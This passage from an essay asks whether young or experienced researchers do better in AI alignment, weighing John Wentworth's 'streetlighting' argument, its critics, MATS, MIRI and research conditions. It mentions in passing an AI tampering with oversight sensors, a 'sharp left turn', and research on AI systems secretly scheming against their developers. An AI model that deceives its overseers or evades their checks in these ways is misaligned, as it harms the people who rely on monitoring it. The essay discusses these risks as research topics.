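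Two assessments from 2026, both explicitly personal estimates, also describe partial success. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, such as how well they comply with their specifications, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the work is done.

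Alignment therefore looks like two fields, because only the work on today's models has something close to a paradigm. The usual argument that young researchers have an advantage applies at most to the work on systems far more capable than people.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* summarises a 2026 retrospective on the field by Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. By its account, Ngo argues that science advances through new concepts that link up into a new ontology, or set of basic categories, and that the old ontology is mostly a nuisance. If he is right, alignment could also resemble physics in 1925, with the experimental approach as the old framework that someone needs to overthrow. But alignment researchers do not agree on any failure as clear as the spectra that the old quantum theory got wrong.

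### A field with less to unlearn

Quantum mechanics helped young physicists partly by making their elders' knowledge of electron orbits less valuable. A field without a paradigm has less knowledge of its own, so newcomers have less to catch up on. But experienced researchers also have less to unlearn, so their experience is less likely to hold them back.

To see the difference, suppose a researcher's ability to make progress is

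G + vS,

where G is general skill, S is knowledge specific to the field, and v is the value of that knowledge. When v is 1 the knowledge helps, when it is 0 the knowledge is useless, and when it is negative the knowledge misleads. Give an experienced researcher G = 6 and a beginner G = 4. In a mature field, let S be 6 for the first and 1 for the second. In a field without a paradigm, let S be 2 and 0.5. All these numbers are invented.

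| Value of the field's knowledge | Mature field: experienced researcher, beginner | Field without a paradigm: experienced researcher, beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful (v = 1) | 12, 5 | 8, 4.5 |
| Useless (v = 0) | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Misleading (v = −0.5) | 3, 3.5 | 5, 3.75 |

The beginner leads only in the mature field whose knowledge has become misleading. In the field without a paradigm, v would have to fall below about −1.3 for the beginner to catch up, compared with −0.4 in the mature field. The best person for the bottom row is someone with G = 6 and S = 0, such as a physicist in her first week of alignment research. Her score would drop if habits from physics misled her.

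Alignment may have had its own small revolution. In the discussion under *The field of AI alignment*, one participant argued that early work on the dangers of AI relied on analogies with evolution and on simplifying assumptions, such as unlimited computing power or a strict boundary between an AI's decisions and the outside world. Neural networks began to succeed in the mid-2010s, and these assumptions did not describe them. The participant considered the slow move to experiments the field's biggest mistake. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* similarly argues that some earlier concerns do not apply to language models.

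Another participant replied that machine learning and most of mathematics use the same idealisations, and that alignment theorists had tried hardest to do without the strict boundary. This participant thought that anyone trying to predict a superintelligent system's behaviour would soon return to the old analogies. If so, the older knowledge is still useful for the part of alignment that lacks a paradigm.

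The alchemy essay advises newcomers to stop reading the literature and think for themselves, starting with an hour of writing down their own ideas, because most past work on alignment is probably as irrelevant as alchemy became to chemists. But its examples are not young people. The Wright brothers, for instance, had no formal training in flight and were 36 and 32 when they first flew in 1903.

Ignoring earlier work can also waste effort. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle language, complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, often reinvent existing methods. So even if the move to language models made much alignment theory obsolete, it made knowledge of machine learning more valuable. The people best placed to benefit were experienced in machine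 learning and new to alignment, and only some of them were young.

### Wentworth's case for physicists

In December 2024, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in detail in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field recruits the wrong newcomers. He had hoped alignment would acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster. He wrote that some paradigm had formed, but around the wrong problems. He described most researchers as "streetlighting", like the drunk in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

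His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people cannot check. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves alignment for AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. He doesn't address the hard problem either, but he produces some small results, feels that he is making progress and keeps his funding, so he stays in the field.

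A short calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose equal numbers of people start on hard and easy problems, and at each funding decision a share h of the first group and a share e of the second have enough to show to continue. After n decisions, the ratio of the first group to the second is

(h/e)ⁿ.

If h is 20 per cent and e is 60 per cent, people on hard problems make up about 4 per cent of those left after three decisions. Recruiting people skilled enough to double h to 40 per cent would raise this to 23 per cent. Replacing the three short grants with one long grant and a single decision would raise it to 25 per cent with the original recruits. Judging by this example, which uses invented percentages, funders could reduce streetlighting without changing whom they recruit.

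Wentworth also thinks people turn away from hard problems before selection has any effect. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would make some failures undetectable. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without reliable sensors, has no idea where to begin and returns to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the harder problem.

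Wentworth says physicists react differently because they can immediately see places to start. He blames the field's dependence on student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. These clubs attract ordinary science undergraduates from ordinary universities, who in his view lack the necessary skill, roughly that of a physics postdoc. He doesn't think the formal qualification is necessary, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He tried to train people faster and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He also wants the physicists to form a mostly separate community, so that the existing field does not draw them towards its easier problems.

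This argument favors experience, but only of a certain kind. A physics postdoc is usually around 30, with a career age of several years and no experience in alignment. Someone who has spent ten years on easy alignment problems would not meet Wentworth's standard, nor would a brilliant 20-year-old who has not yet learned the mathematics.

### The replies to Wentworth

Someone with knowledge of MATS replied that undergraduates made up only about 20 per cent of its fellows over roughly four programmes, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among the sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an introductory course, the forum LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. These figures weaken Wentworth's claim about student clubs, though they cover only one selective programme, and working professionals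 may also lack the skills he has in mind.

Others doubted that physicists have the right skills. One participant thought a preparadigmatic field mainly needs people who can form new concepts, notice their own confusion and tolerate it for years. Darwin and Einstein both went years without publishable results on their main questions. Wentworth answered that he valued physicists less for raw intelligence than for the many mathematical tools they know. People usually get started on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something in another subject and borrowing the tools that worked there. He thought people could learn most of these tools on their own if they stayed motivated.

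His explanation is the opposite of the worry that experts recognise familiar patterns too quickly. They could both be right, because knowing many subjects gives researchers more analogies to choose from, while working for a long time in one subject makes a single analogy hard to resist. That would favour broad training over a long career in one speciality, which is consistent with generalists scoring higher for disruption than specialists.

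Wentworth offers little evidence that physicists make progress on alignment beyond his own experience and the people at ILIAD, a theory conference, where he saw many attendees doing useful work. But physicists who found no way into the problem had little reason to attend. One participant in the discussion asked what happens when someone gives the core problems to physics postdocs in general, and whether the conference had led to anything half a year later, but the discussion contains no answer.

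The more basic objection is that the easy problems may be the right ones. One participant compared alignment with AI itself, where some old-school researchers in language processing and computer vision long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that avoided the real problem of intelligence. In *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, expects alignment to advance through experiments and rough intuitions because nearly all progress in deep learning came that way. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who was quoted in the discussion, observed in 2017 that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics.

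Wentworth conceded that a field can progress even if most of its work is poor, but he complained that in alignment the poor work also attracts the most people. The other participant replied that this had been true of AI too, since the paper that described how language models improve with scale went almost unnoticed at first. The two agreed that interpretability might eventually handle the core problems, though Wentworth thought it would need about ten times as long as the field seems to have.

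People can also persist too long with a hard problem. The participant who counted the conflicting lists guessed that such persistence had done about as much harm as streetlighting, because most theorists must be wrong about which problems are central. Someone else thought Wentworth had given up on debate and on eliciting latent knowledge at the first apparent obstacle, without proof that they couldn't work. If these critics are right, Alice should perhaps have stayed longer, and a physicist's confidence could keep him on a doomed approach for a decade.

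The discussion settled little, judging by two later reviews. One reviewer rated the post −4 and thought 80 per cent of it expressed a taste for physics-like research. The other rated it +4, but thought people with well-developed research taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace hope, by contrast, that one of the field's new researchers might be a year away from a crucial insight. If each newcomer has some chance of finding one, more newcomers make a discovery more likely. But a commenter on their post doubted that a field's progress increases with the number of people in it. And if Wentworth is right that most recruits cannot get started on the core problems, many newcomers have no chance of such an insight.

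### Founders and their recruits

Nate Soares, who leads the institute that Yudkowsky founded, agrees with Wentworth that the field neglects the hardest problem. For Soares, that problem is a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but its alignment does not. He thinks many existing safety measures would then break.

Wentworth cites this post to support his explanation, but it fits only partly. Soares criticised research proposals that people in the field had already worked out, not undergraduates' first projects. If those proposals miss the hard problem, a shortage of skilled beginners cannot be the only reason. People who consider the proposals promising would reply that Soares has misjudged where the difficulty lies.

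The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also shows how founders can shape the people who follow them. A participant in the discussion of *The field of AI alignment* had received MIRI's support and credited it with important progress, but still thought it had suffered from an echo chamber and its founders' biases. The participant also thought MIRI had paid too little attention to earlier research out of hubris. When MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that its whole approach was hopeless, although the participant considered the approach's aims essential to any serious work on alignment.

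Young researchers may be especially open to this kind of influence because, without textbooks, they learn what matters from whoever teaches them first. The alchemy essay complains that the field's leaders seemed hostile to anyone who questioned their ideas, unless that person was "an idealistic undergrad" or an orthodox effective altruist. In *What just happened?*, Ngo criticises the community for its reluctance, until recently, to challenge AI companies. These are critics' views, but they count against the assumption that a young field must be independent-minded.

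Training programmes can have the same effect. A physics doctoral student asked in the discussion how to start on alignment, and worried that MATS would lead to streetlighting. One participant agreed, and said someone in the student's position would do better thinking from scratch on $30,000 a year, because a programme's social pressure lasts after it ends. A defender of MATS answered that beginners gain a great deal from good mentors and from peers who criticise their ideas, but agreed that some should have a year or two of unconditional funding. Such funding could let students get a mentor's help without depending on the mentor's approval for their next grant.

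### Conditions of work then and now

Young physicists in 1925 benefited from their working conditions as well as from the state of their theory. The table compares those conditions with the ones in alignment.

| Condition | Quantum theory in 1925 | Alignment now |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Known spectra could test a theory within months | Under an hour for some experiments, none yet for systems far beyond people |
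| Equipment | Pen and paper for theorists | One GPU for small experiments, over 100,000 to train a leading model |
| Cost of error | A wrong theory mostly cost its authors time | A flawed safety method could end up in widely used systems |
| Publication | Physics journals | Preprints, blog posts and company reports |
| Routine research | People did all of it | AI systems do some of it |

Fast feedback should favour newcomers, because beginners who can test an idea the same day need less help from a mentor to discover that it is wrong. One GPU could complete up to 48 training runs of 30 minutes each in a day, while Transformer notes that publishable results in biology or astrophysics can take an entire six-year doctorate. The speed of the training runs is well documented, but its effect on beginners is an inference. Beginners may also learn to raise benchmark scores without learning whether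 a fix works elsewhere, which Anthropic says researchers still have to check.

It is less clear whether slow feedback favours younger or older researchers. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, thinks people get confused when they reason abstractly for a long time without testing their ideas against reality. If he is right, ten years of untested alignment theory may not have improved anyone's judgment, and the most useful experience would come from subjects where mistakes show up. Slow feedback may also favour people with influence. The economist Robin Hanson distinguishes organisations in which people gain by being right from those in which they gain by agreeing with colleagues. One participant in the forum discussion feared that people in alignment had come to gain by agreeing, because nobody can yet show which strategies work on systems as intelligent as people. There is no direct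 evidence on whether this helps older researchers.

The need for large computing resources favours people with good positions. Transformer reports that the computing to train a leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas less than a decade ago a university laboratory could still train a language model. Early bacteriology was similar, in that Wray thought middle-aged scientists did well there because they had equipment and colleagues. But a 25-year-old can get computing resources by joining an AI company, although Transformer adds that some company employees report having little more access than academics. Theorists and people who run small experiments do not need such resources. Whether the costs favour older researchers depends on who inside the companies decides what to run.

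A high cost of error probably favours experience, though mainly in checking ideas. Suppose a field produces 20 bold proposals and each has a 5 per cent chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent,

so it makes sense to let many people try. But about 19 of the proposals will be wrong. If reviewers mistakenly approve 10 per cent of the wrong ones, about two bad methods get through, and if they approve 2 per cent, the expected number falls to about 0.4. Newcomers can supply the proposals, but the reviewers need to know how such methods fail.

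This comparison is the least certain, because it rests on reasoning rather than on any study of who makes or catches errors in alignment. Experienced people can also share a bias. A paper described in Transformer compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with research on ape language 50 years ago. The paper warns that a small, close community worried about AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. A sceptical outside expert might catch such a mistake more easily than a veteran of the field.

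Publishing outside academic review removes one barrier for newcomers. Marius Hobbhahn, who now heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, whereas anyone can post on LessWrong the same day. Without review, readers need another way to decide what deserves attention, and they may rely on people they already know. To join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, people must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

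The lack of published failures also favours time in the field over age. Several people in the forum discussion said that alignment researchers rarely report failed projects. Long-standing members may hear of these failures privately, while newcomers, whether they are 22 or 50, can waste months repeating them. The evidence consists of interviews and personal accounts, and no one seems to have compared the field's informal system with academic review.

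AI systems that take over routine research could help either younger or more experienced researchers. If agents run the experiments, people will mostly choose problems and judge results, which requires research taste and may favor the experienced. Consistent with this, employers interviewed by MATS expected less demand for junior technical work. Juniors may also lose the simple projects that used to teach them taste. But the same agents search the literature and write code, so a 23-year-old with a good idea may no longer need to spend years learning how to test it or persuade a professor to lend a team. That would reduce what Jones calls the burden of knowledge, since a researcher could work at the frontier with less training.

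Anthropic's agents are only modest evidence for either outcome. The company chose tasks where a benchmark can measure whether a fix works, partly because automating them is comparatively safe. It cites a 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous where people judge the work and may miss its errors. Experienced judgment should therefore stay useful longest on problems that lack good tests, which are also the ones that lack a paradigm.
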